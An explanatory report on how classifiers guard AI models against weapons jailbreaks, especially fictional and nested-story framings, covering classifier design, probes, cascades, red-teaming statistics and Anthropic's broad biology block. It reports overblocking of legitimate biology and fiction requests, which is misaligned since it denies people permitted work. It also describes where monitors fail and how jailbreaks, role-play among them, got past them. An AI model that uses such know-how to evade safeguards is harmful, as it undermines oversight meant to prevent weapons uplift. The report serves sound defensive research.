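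The name "transfer" may slightly overstate how much the method relies on jailbreaks transferring between models. OPT-125M, one of the draft models, is a plain text predictor without refusal training, so a prompt can get an unsafe draft from it without overcoming any safeguards. The system may work mainly because the drafts reveal what a prompt is asking for. That would still be useful against nested requests, where the purpose of the story becomes clearer once someone writes it.

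The safeguard has not yet had a serious test on weapons topics. The attacks covered 50 harmful goals in areas such as hacking, fraud and misinformation. A draft model this small would probably write nonsense about advanced biology, and a classifier might not recognise it as dangerous. The system handled 98% of harmless prompts correctly, but these were everyday writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. A novelist's scene in a weapons laboratory would be much harder to classify, because a clumsy draft of a harmless scene could look unsafe.

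## How classifiers judge a request inside a fictional frame

The draft-model safeguard checks what a story would contain once a model had written it. The safety classifiers around commercial models apply a similar test to real exchanges, and should judge them by the information the user would receive. A working method is as dangerous in a novel as in a manual, so a fictional frame should not excuse it. But a harmless story should be allowed even if it is set in a weapons laboratory.

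### What the verdict should depend on

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out any use of them to help create biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed rules for a classifier, in an example constitution for chemical weapons. The section on harmful content covers "any conversation" about acquiring, producing or weaponising the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. The section on harmless content is much longer and includes school chemistry, fireworks, forensic science and vague or very basic information about chemical weapons.

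These rules sort content by subject and never mention fiction, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from them.

| Exchange | What the user could learn | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request, answered with a working method | The method | Block |
| The same request in a story, where a character explains the method | The method | Block |
| The same request in a story within a story | The method | Block |
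| A tense scene in a weapons laboratory that gives no method | Nothing of practical use | Allow |
| A scene where a character mentions very basic facts about a weapon | What an encyclopedia would say | Allow |
| A fantasy about an invented poison with magical ingredients | Nothing about real substances | Allow |
| A role-play that asks for a method, answered with a scene that leaves it out | Nothing of practical use | Allow the answer, though the prompt alone may justify a block |
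| A heist story with advice on counterfeiting money | Possibly something harmful, but not about weapons | Allow, and leave it to other safeguards |

The constitution covers requests for harmful information as well as answers that provide it, so a classifier may block a role-play prompt even when the model would have responded with a harmless scene. The heist story passes because the constitution lists counterfeiting, hacking and many other crimes as harmless "with respect to chemical weapons". A narrow classifier is easier to train than one that has to recognise every kind of wrongdoing.

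The hard cases are scenes with accurate science that a student could find in a textbook. Where to draw the boundary depends partly on how many harmless scenes a developer is willing to block. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5's biology classifier a safety margin, so that it also blocks some content that is very likely benign.

### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues used the constitution to produce the classifiers' training data. They started with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to answer requests but had not trained to refuse harmful ones. This model wrote requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model filtered out accidental refusals.

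The team then translated the examples, paraphrased them and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes, while keeping their meaning. A language model also generated new attacks from descriptions of existing techniques.

This rewriting is the main reason to expect the classifier to recognize a harmful request inside a fictional frame. If a harmful request keeps its label after the team turns it into a role-play, the classifier has to learn to judge the request by its purpose, whatever its form. As with the consistency training that Irpan and colleagues tested, the data also needs harmless requests in the same framings, or the classifier may learn to flag every role-play. The training data for the version that red-teamers attacked included rewritten versions of both harmful and harmless requests.

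Sharma and colleagues found that adding explicit rules for what counts as harmless can significantly improve a classifier, and that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally help. The team withholds some details for security, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the training data covers fiction.

### One classifier for the prompt and one for the answer

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, used an input classifier for the prompt and an output classifier for the answer. The output classifier didn't have access to the prompt. It ran while the model was still writing, because users expect text to appear immediately, and at each token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

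During training, the team gradually moved the output classifier towards using its highest score so far:

pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ),

where s₁ to sₜ are the scores up to token t. Suppose that the restaurant assistant writes a play about its secret soup, and that the classifier gives one score per line for simplicity. The first four lines score 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.20, so the highest score so far is 0.05, 0.10, 0.80 and 0.80. With a threshold of 0.7, the play stops at the third line, where the cook reveals the quantities. A harmless ending can't bring the score back down, which is sensible because the system can't take back text that the customer has already read.

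A classifier that recognises harm only near the end of an answer would stop it too late. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. The team also cut off each answer at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it, and a language model judged whether the text before that point was still harmful. It judged the text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

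### How well the first generation worked

The two best-known results for the first generation come from different systems. One was a prototype that covered all four CBRN fields. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and role-play was one of the many techniques they used. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's.

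But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that blocks nearly half of all requests will stop many attacks even if it recognises them poorly, so the red-teaming result is weak evidence of what a usable classifier could do.

The other system covered only chemical weapons and was much more practical. The team tested it on automatically generated jailbreak attempts, including methods kept out of the training data. Claude refused 14% of these held-out attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025), this increase was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%. Because the test used automatically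 generated attacks, it doesn't show how well the system would resist people who keep adapting to it.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a test that helps show whether jailbreaks that defeat one layer tend to defeat the others. They took a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts and added the safeguards one at a time.

| Safeguards | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
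| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and an input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training had little effect on these prompts. The input classifier stopped about six-sevenths of the attacks that got past refusal training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest, so the layers evidently didn't all miss the same attacks. These figures combine every technique, however, and the layers could have more misses in common on nested fiction.

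Even partial success could be useful to an attacker, and Sharma and colleagues made a rough estimate of how useful. Their most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions. They therefore assume that an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps in a project and a partial answer for the other 40%. They also assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. The average chance of completing a step is then

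0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

For a ten-step project, the chance of completing every step falls to about 7%, from the 60% calculated earlier for an unguarded model. This is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. The estimate may overstate the protection because it treats the steps as independent, whereas a person could notice a failure and ask again.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the guarded model. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic lists role-play among the most successful strategies, so fictional framing still helped somewhat against the first generation of classifiers. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether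 an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week.

### Reading the prompt and answer together

Classifiers that judged prompts and answers separately missed some exchanges that are recognisably harmful only when both are read together. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt.

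Suppose a character in the restaurant's play says, "Two spoonfuls, then stir." Someone who sees only that line can't tell whether it gives away the recipe for the house soup or describes a cup of tea, but someone who also sees the customer's request can. Context may also help clear harmless fiction, since a speech full of threats looks less alarming when the user has asked for a villain's monologue.

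The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. It then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time in the context of the whole conversation. The team didn't need a special training method, since its standard input classifiers also worked well on complete exchanges. The new classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model processed the answers.

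### Reserving the expensive classifier for suspicious exchanges

Very few exchanges have anything to do with weapons, so the team built a cascade to avoid running a compute-heavy classifier on all of them. A first classifier that needs less computation reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second, more accurate classifier. A false alarm from the first classifier takes some extra computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the team could make that classifier very sensitive.

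In the first cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the more accurate second one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. If the second classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, 100 exchanges take about 33 units for the first check and ten for the second. The first classifier therefore accounted for about three-quarters of the total compute, so it was the obvious part to improve.

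If the low-compute first classifier in a cascade misses an attack, the attack never reaches the more accurate second one. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%.

Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, but its first check looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's approach would probably send most novels about virologists to the second check. This need not cause problems for novelists if the second check can recognise a harmless scene.

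### Probes that use the model's own activations

In its final system, Anthropic replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe that uses activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds a constant:

z = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The result z is called a logit. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and higher values correspond to higher probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the costs for two open-weight models from Google's Gemma family. A probe on the larger model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion to run the smaller model as a separate classifier.

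Probes may be particularly useful against nested fiction, because they might pick up the internal signs of harm that Chowdhury and colleagues found in models that went on to comply. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test fiction separately, so this is a hypothesis. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims more generally that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its output. But probes could still miss some attacks, because some persuasion-based jailbreaks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also weakened the internal signal of harm.

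One odd word can make a probe's logit jump, and a system that reacts to the highest single score would then stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the logits over the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M,

where the lowercase m in the last subscript is the same number as M. The table gives invented logits for the first eight tokens of two plays, with M = 4. Play A mentions the secret soup once, while Play B recites the recipe.

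| Token | Play A, logit | Play A, average | Play B, logit | Play B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | – | −3 | – |
| 2 | −2 | – | −2 | – |
| 3 | −3 | – | 1 | – |
| 4 | 6 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −3 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 7 | −3 | −0.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | −2 | −2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

If the system stops an answer when the score exceeds 1, then without averaging it would stop both plays at the fourth token, and the harmless play would have the higher peak. With averaging, Play A continues and Play B stops at the fifth token. Averaging delays the stop slightly, so the user sees a little more of the recipe. Anthropic's team got the best results with a window of about 16 tokens. The deployed system uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and needs less memory.

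Long stories also make a probe harder to train. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a story can be harmless for several pages before it reveals anything. If two plays share an opening scene and only one goes on to give the recipe, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared scene. The team therefore weights the training penalty at each position:

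wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄),

where the sum runs over all the averaged positions. For the five averages in Play B, the weights are about 1%, 5%, 18%, 38% and 38%, so training concentrates on the recipe. In a harmless play, most of the weight falls on the passage that looks most suspicious, which teaches the probe not to raise a false alarm there.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teaming, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two separate classifiers and nearly as many as the larger one. Its errors were also less correlated with the classifiers' errors than the classifiers' errors were with each other, so combining it with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. This supports the argument for safeguards that fail in different ways. However, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests.

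The final system uses the probe to check all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate exchange classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose a scene about a jealous chef gets a logit of 2 from the probe and −3 from the exchange classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the scene passes if the threshold is 0. If the exchange classifier had given it a 1, the final score would be 1.55 and the system would block it.

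### Red-teaming the second generation

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to make four systems answer eight CBRN questions. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The baseline was Anthropic's implementation of the earlier design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers.

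| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half that of the separate classifiers, but the difference could easily be due to chance because the comparison is based on only 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 about a quarter of the time.

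Combining the three newer systems gives somewhat stronger evidence. Red-teamers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 4% of the time. This calculation treats the discoveries as independent, which may be wrong if one skilled person found several. The tests also differed, since the team gave later red-teamers sample questions and scoring guides, changed the rewards and replaced half of the target questions. The extra help should have made the newer systems look worse, but some of the new questions may have been harder.

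The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in sufficient detail. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the rate for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce about one such jailbreak on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of producing none. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find.

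These results can depend on who does the testing. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the first cascade in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. In the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, Cunningham and colleagues call this cascade a "production-grade" defence and say that no attack in the red-teaming answered all eight questions. The full paper mentions the experts' success in a footnote. The final system has a lower measured rate of vulnerabilities, but its clean record against universal jailbreaks comes from the same kind of programme that missed the first cascade's weaknesses. Tests by outsiders are an important check on Anthropic's own results.

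Faults in the surrounding software matter as well. During the prototype's red-teaming, a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak even though the classifier had worked.

### Flag rates for one million exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation, but the two rates measure different things. The 0.05% is the share of traffic flagged over a month by a system covering all CBRN topics. The 0.38% is the estimated increase in refusals, in a fairly small sample, from classifiers covering only chemical weapons. The table shows how widely the rates vary among Anthropic's systems.

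| System | Rate | Flags per million |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamed prototype | About 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved first generation, CBRN | About 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved first generation, chemical weapons only | 0.38% (increase) | 3,800 |
| Separate classifiers in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| First cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 500 |

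The final system's rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% of the separate classifiers in the same paper, which are the fairest comparison. The final system flags more traffic than the first cascade but needs about an eighth as much computation. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

In the final system, the probe sends about 55,000 of every million exchanges for a second check. The system flags 500 of the million and lets through more than 99% of those sent for the second check. An exchange that looks alarming at first therefore has a good chance of passing, which matters for fiction about weapons.

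The flag rate doesn't show how many of the 500 flags are correct. If 20 of the million exchanges are real attempts to get help with weapons and the system catches 19 of them, the other 481 flags are false alarms, even though the system wrongly flags only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. When real attempts are this rare, most flags will be false unless the classifier wrongly flags harmless exchanges far less often than that.

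These mistakes are also unlikely to affect all users equally. If 1% of exchanges touch on chemistry, biology or weapons and all the flags fall on them, the system flags one in 20 of them. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A thriller writer could therefore be flagged much more often than the average rate suggests.

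Some false flags result from the form of a message. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters*, a help page for customers, warns that harmless encoded data and long or intricate instructions can trigger the filters. A detailed set-up for an innocent role-play might trigger them for the same reason. Fantasy can also cause false flags. *There be Dragons* (Minton, 2026) describes how a question about dragons in a work of fiction set off Claude Fable's safeguards in June 2026. One anecdote can't establish how often this happens, but it is a clear case of a classifier blocking a subject it should have allowed.

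## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier and its false positives

A classifier can judge most stories by the information in them. This is often not enough in professional biology, because much of the knowledge is dual-use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it avoided the problem by blocking almost all biology requests, including many harmless ones. Anthropic narrowed the block two months later.

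### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, with some safeguards lifted. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough. It was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they outperformed specialised protein models on a step in gene-therapy design, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for it.

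Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers also disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, while some ordinary research looks dangerous. For example, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A classifier that reads only text can't check whether a user works in a vaccine laboratory or teaches a biology course. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention fiction, but a claim to be writing a novel is just as hard to verify.

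Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier so that people in other fields could use the model. It estimates that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

When the classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers in Fable 5's place. This fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and later Claude Opus 5. A fallback is milder than a refusal because a novelist whose outbreak scene triggers the classifier can still get a scene. It also limits what an attacker can gain, since even a fully jailbroken fallback model can give only the help it is capable of.

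This protection lasts only while the fallback model remains clearly weaker or has strong safeguards of its own. On a protein-design test reported in Anthropic's later product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. One drug-design test is weak evidence about weapons, but it suggests that Anthropic needs to reassess the fallback model with every release.

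At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure also covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. As with the flag rates of earlier classifiers, the rate among biologists could be much higher than the average over all users.

### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the safety margin using its cybersecurity classifiers. The margin consists of requests that a classifier blocks even though they are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Fable 5's biology classifier also has a margin.

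Suppose the restaurant with the secret soup adds a classifier that scores each request from 0 to 1. A higher score means the customer is more likely to be trying to get the recipe.

| Request | Score | Seeks the secret recipe? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing time | 0.02 | No |
| How long to boil an egg | 0.10 | No |
| Whether the house soup contains nuts | 0.25 | No |
| A play in which a waiter spills the soup | 0.35 | No |
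| A play in which a cook teaches an apprentice to make the soup | 0.45 | Yes |
| How to make vegetable stock at home | 0.50 | No |
| How to make an ordinary tomato soup | 0.60 | No |
| The house soup's ingredients by weight | 0.75 | Yes |
| The recipe for the house soup | 0.95 | Yes |

The restaurant then has to choose the score at which blocking starts.

| Block at or above | Recipe requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
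|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| 0.4 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 |

No boundary separates all the harmful requests from the harmless ones, because the nested request for the recipe scores lower than two harmless cooking questions. Lowering the boundary from 0.7 to 0.4 catches the nested request but also blocks both questions. Lowering it to 0.2 blocks two more harmless requests and catches no more harmful ones. The range between 0.2 and 0.4 is a safety margin that is useful only if some customers disguise harmful requests well enough to score within it.

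How wide to make the margin depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the cost of letting a harmful request through and C_block the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_block,

which is the same as

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the classifier should block every request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback answer makes wrongful blocks half as bad, that threshold drops to about 0.5%. Fallbacks therefore make a wide safety margin easier to justify.

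For biological weapons, a missed threat could do so much harm that the formula favours blocking even very unlikely threats. But nobody can estimate that harm precisely, and wrongful blocks delay medical research, which could also lead to deaths.

### What changed in August

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail. It had asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

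The change mainly helps students, healthcare professionals and people with everyday health questions. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to Opus 5 after the update. The company acknowledges that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

Retraining a classifier can reduce false positives without the missed requests that can come from raising the boundary. If the restaurant retrains its classifier so that the questions about stock and tomato soup both score 0.10, it can keep the boundary at 0.2 and block two harmless requests instead of four, while still catching every request for the recipe. If it raises the boundary to 0.7 instead, it blocks no harmless requests but misses the nested request for the recipe.

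Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, and that it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. But it gave no miss rate alongside the 85% figure. Fallbacks would also fall if the classifier missed more harmful requests, so the drop alone is not evidence that it has become more accurate.

It is also unclear which requests the figure covers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported about 85% fewer blocked questions, which matches the August announcement. In September, however, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied the same percentage only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

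The two readings of the 85% figure could give substantially different results. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 900 on benign elementary questions and 100 on dual-use research, and the new one still blocks all 100 dual-use requests. If total fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 remain and only 50 of them are benign, so benign fallbacks fell by 94%. If the 85% applies only to benign questions, 135 benign fallbacks remain and total fallbacks fell by about 77%.

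Neither version of the figure measures how much the update helped fiction writers. Anthropic's examples of improvement are about health and education, so a question like the one about fictional dragons that triggered Fable's safeguards in June might still trigger them.

### Grading jailbreaks by what they unblock

A wide safety margin makes reports of jailbreaks harder to interpret, because the classifier also blocks harmless biology questions. A user who tricks the system into answering one of these has bypassed a safeguard without learning anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a universal jailbreak would unblock all the harmful behaviours the classifier is meant to prevent.

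At the end of June, Anthropic judged all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported so far to be minor. Widening the classifier's safety margin blocks more harmless material, which gives attackers more of it to unblock. The number of reported jailbreaks can therefore rise even while the dangerous material becomes better protected.

After a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

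The early draft that Anthropic published covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level. The last column of the table is an assessment of how well each axis would suit CBRN jailbreaks, which the draft doesn't cover.

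| Axis | A cyber jailbreak scores higher if | Fit with CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes an attacker further beyond existing tools | Good in principle, but hard to test safely |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets or tasks | Good, because a weapons project needs many answers |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | Poor, because laboratory work is a separate obstacle |
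| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Good |

Capability gain is essentially uplift. If a jailbreak scores zero on this axis, scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as merely informational. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the vulnerability before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

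This moving baseline could understate the capability gain from jailbreaks that transfer. Suppose one nested story gets five companies' models to give the same dangerous help, which no search engine offers. Each company could count the other four models as existing tools and score its own capability gain at zero, even though the five models together have given attackers a new ability. Breadth wouldn't correct this, because it counts tasks and targets, not models. For CBRN, it would be safer to measure the gain against non-AI sources and against models whose safeguards are working.

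Once a software flaw is public, the developer can issue a fix that users can install quickly. Defences against a pathogen are rarely as quick, so a widely available biological method can remain dangerous long after it stops being new.

The axis for ease of weaponisation would need the most revision. A model can write an attack program that runs immediately, but someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. These are much harder for novices, like those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, to obtain than for a state weapons programme, so a CBRN scale should score the same jailbreak separately for each group.

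Capability gain is also harder to measure. Cybersecurity researchers can test an attack on an isolated computer, but nobody can responsibly build a weapon to check a model's answer. Assessors would have to rely on expert judgement, as in Amazon's uplift study, or on harmless substitute tasks.

Adding the scores could understate the severity of rare but catastrophic jailbreaks. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives expert-level help with one part of a weapon might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, while a well-known trick that gives slight help with many tasks might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the provisional level, but not lower it, for reasons such as a single output severe enough to require a response. For CBRN, the highest score for capability gain should probably put a jailbreak at the top level automatically.

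### Costs to legitimate users

The most troubling reported case of over-blocking involves the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Digital Trends, relaying a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers there who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This second-hand account doesn't identify the Claude model or establish whether the restrictions slowed the response to the outbreak. If it is accurate, the safeguards hindered the people best placed to reduce biological harm when they needed quick answers.

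OpenAI has reportedly been more reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug developers rely on its models. But according to the same report, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved the model. Experts who later reviewed some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI has banned accounts involved in such exchanges.

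Fallbacks can also confuse people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Either Opus 4.8 answered them or the system refused them. Anthropic had promised to inform users of every fallback, but its programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Someone testing jailbreaks could easily blame Fable 5 for a harmful answer from Opus 4.8.

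### Verified access for life scientists

Anthropic mainly responds to these false positives by verifying users. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic planned to offer a small number of researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. By September, it instead described access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and all other safeguards still in place. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and only a set of US organisations could use the model.

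Life scientists can now apply to the programme for access to Mythos 5.2, the newer model, although Anthropic still limits access to vetted organisations. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so that Anthropic doesn't have to retain it.

Verification gives Anthropic information that no classifier could reliably get from a prompt, but a capable researcher without a suitable institution may fail the checks, and a malicious one may pass. The people Anthropic blocked in September over possible weapons work were scientists, so a professional background does not guarantee safe use, which is a good reason to keep monitoring verified users. Vetting also takes time, so a public-health agency would need to enrol before an outbreak begins.

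The programme doesn't help novelists, but false positives affect them less because the fallback model can usually write the scene they need.

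## Independent tests of deployed safeguards

Most of the evidence on how well Anthropic's classifiers work comes from Anthropic. Outsiders have also attacked commercial products and found much larger differences between companies than language models' shared weaknesses would suggest.

Two groups have run the most systematic tests. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, compared four companies' flagship models under identical conditions in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023, but its overview of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, doesn't name them.

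### The same attacks on four products

FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, covers Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI used the companies' developer interfaces, so an attack had to get past both the model's refusals and any filters the company ran. The main experiments on transfer, by contrast, tested models without external filters.

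The team collected 67 known techniques, including narrative and role-play framings, from published research, code repositories and online communities. It combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer designed another 500. It left out methods that repeatedly adapt an attack to the target's replies, which can be more powerful but cost much more to run.

FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed to check that the information itself was harmful. The other half stated a harmful purpose more openly. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak in a domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

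Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. It tested the remaining attacks on another 24 requests, again with a 50% cut-off. It used the full set of 72 requests only for attacks that also passed this second round.

An answer counted as a success only if automated graders judged it compliant, relevant and specific enough to cover at least half of the harmful details in a rubric. The Enkrypt AI study used a much looser rule, under which repeating harmful content from the prompt was enough. When FAR.AI compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers, it found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The published counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too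 high.

The four products looked fairly similar without a jailbreak but differed much more with one. FAR.AI made each of the 360 direct requests ten times. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none.

| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
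|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks met that standard on Grok 4.5, compared with about 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks. Across the two weaker products and five domains, the success rates of expert and random attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use a low-effort random search to find its product's weak points before any expert attacks it.

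### Why a cost is more informative than a success rate

An average success rate doesn't show whether a persistent attacker would find a jailbreak that works repeatedly. Suppose a tester tries 100 attacks on each of two models, and both have an average success rate of 5%. On the first model, every attack succeeds on 5% of requests. On the second, five attacks succeed on every request and the other 95 never succeed. Someone with a long series of questions could get them all answered by the second model by reusing one of those five attacks, while reusing any single attack on the first model would get only about 5% of them answered.

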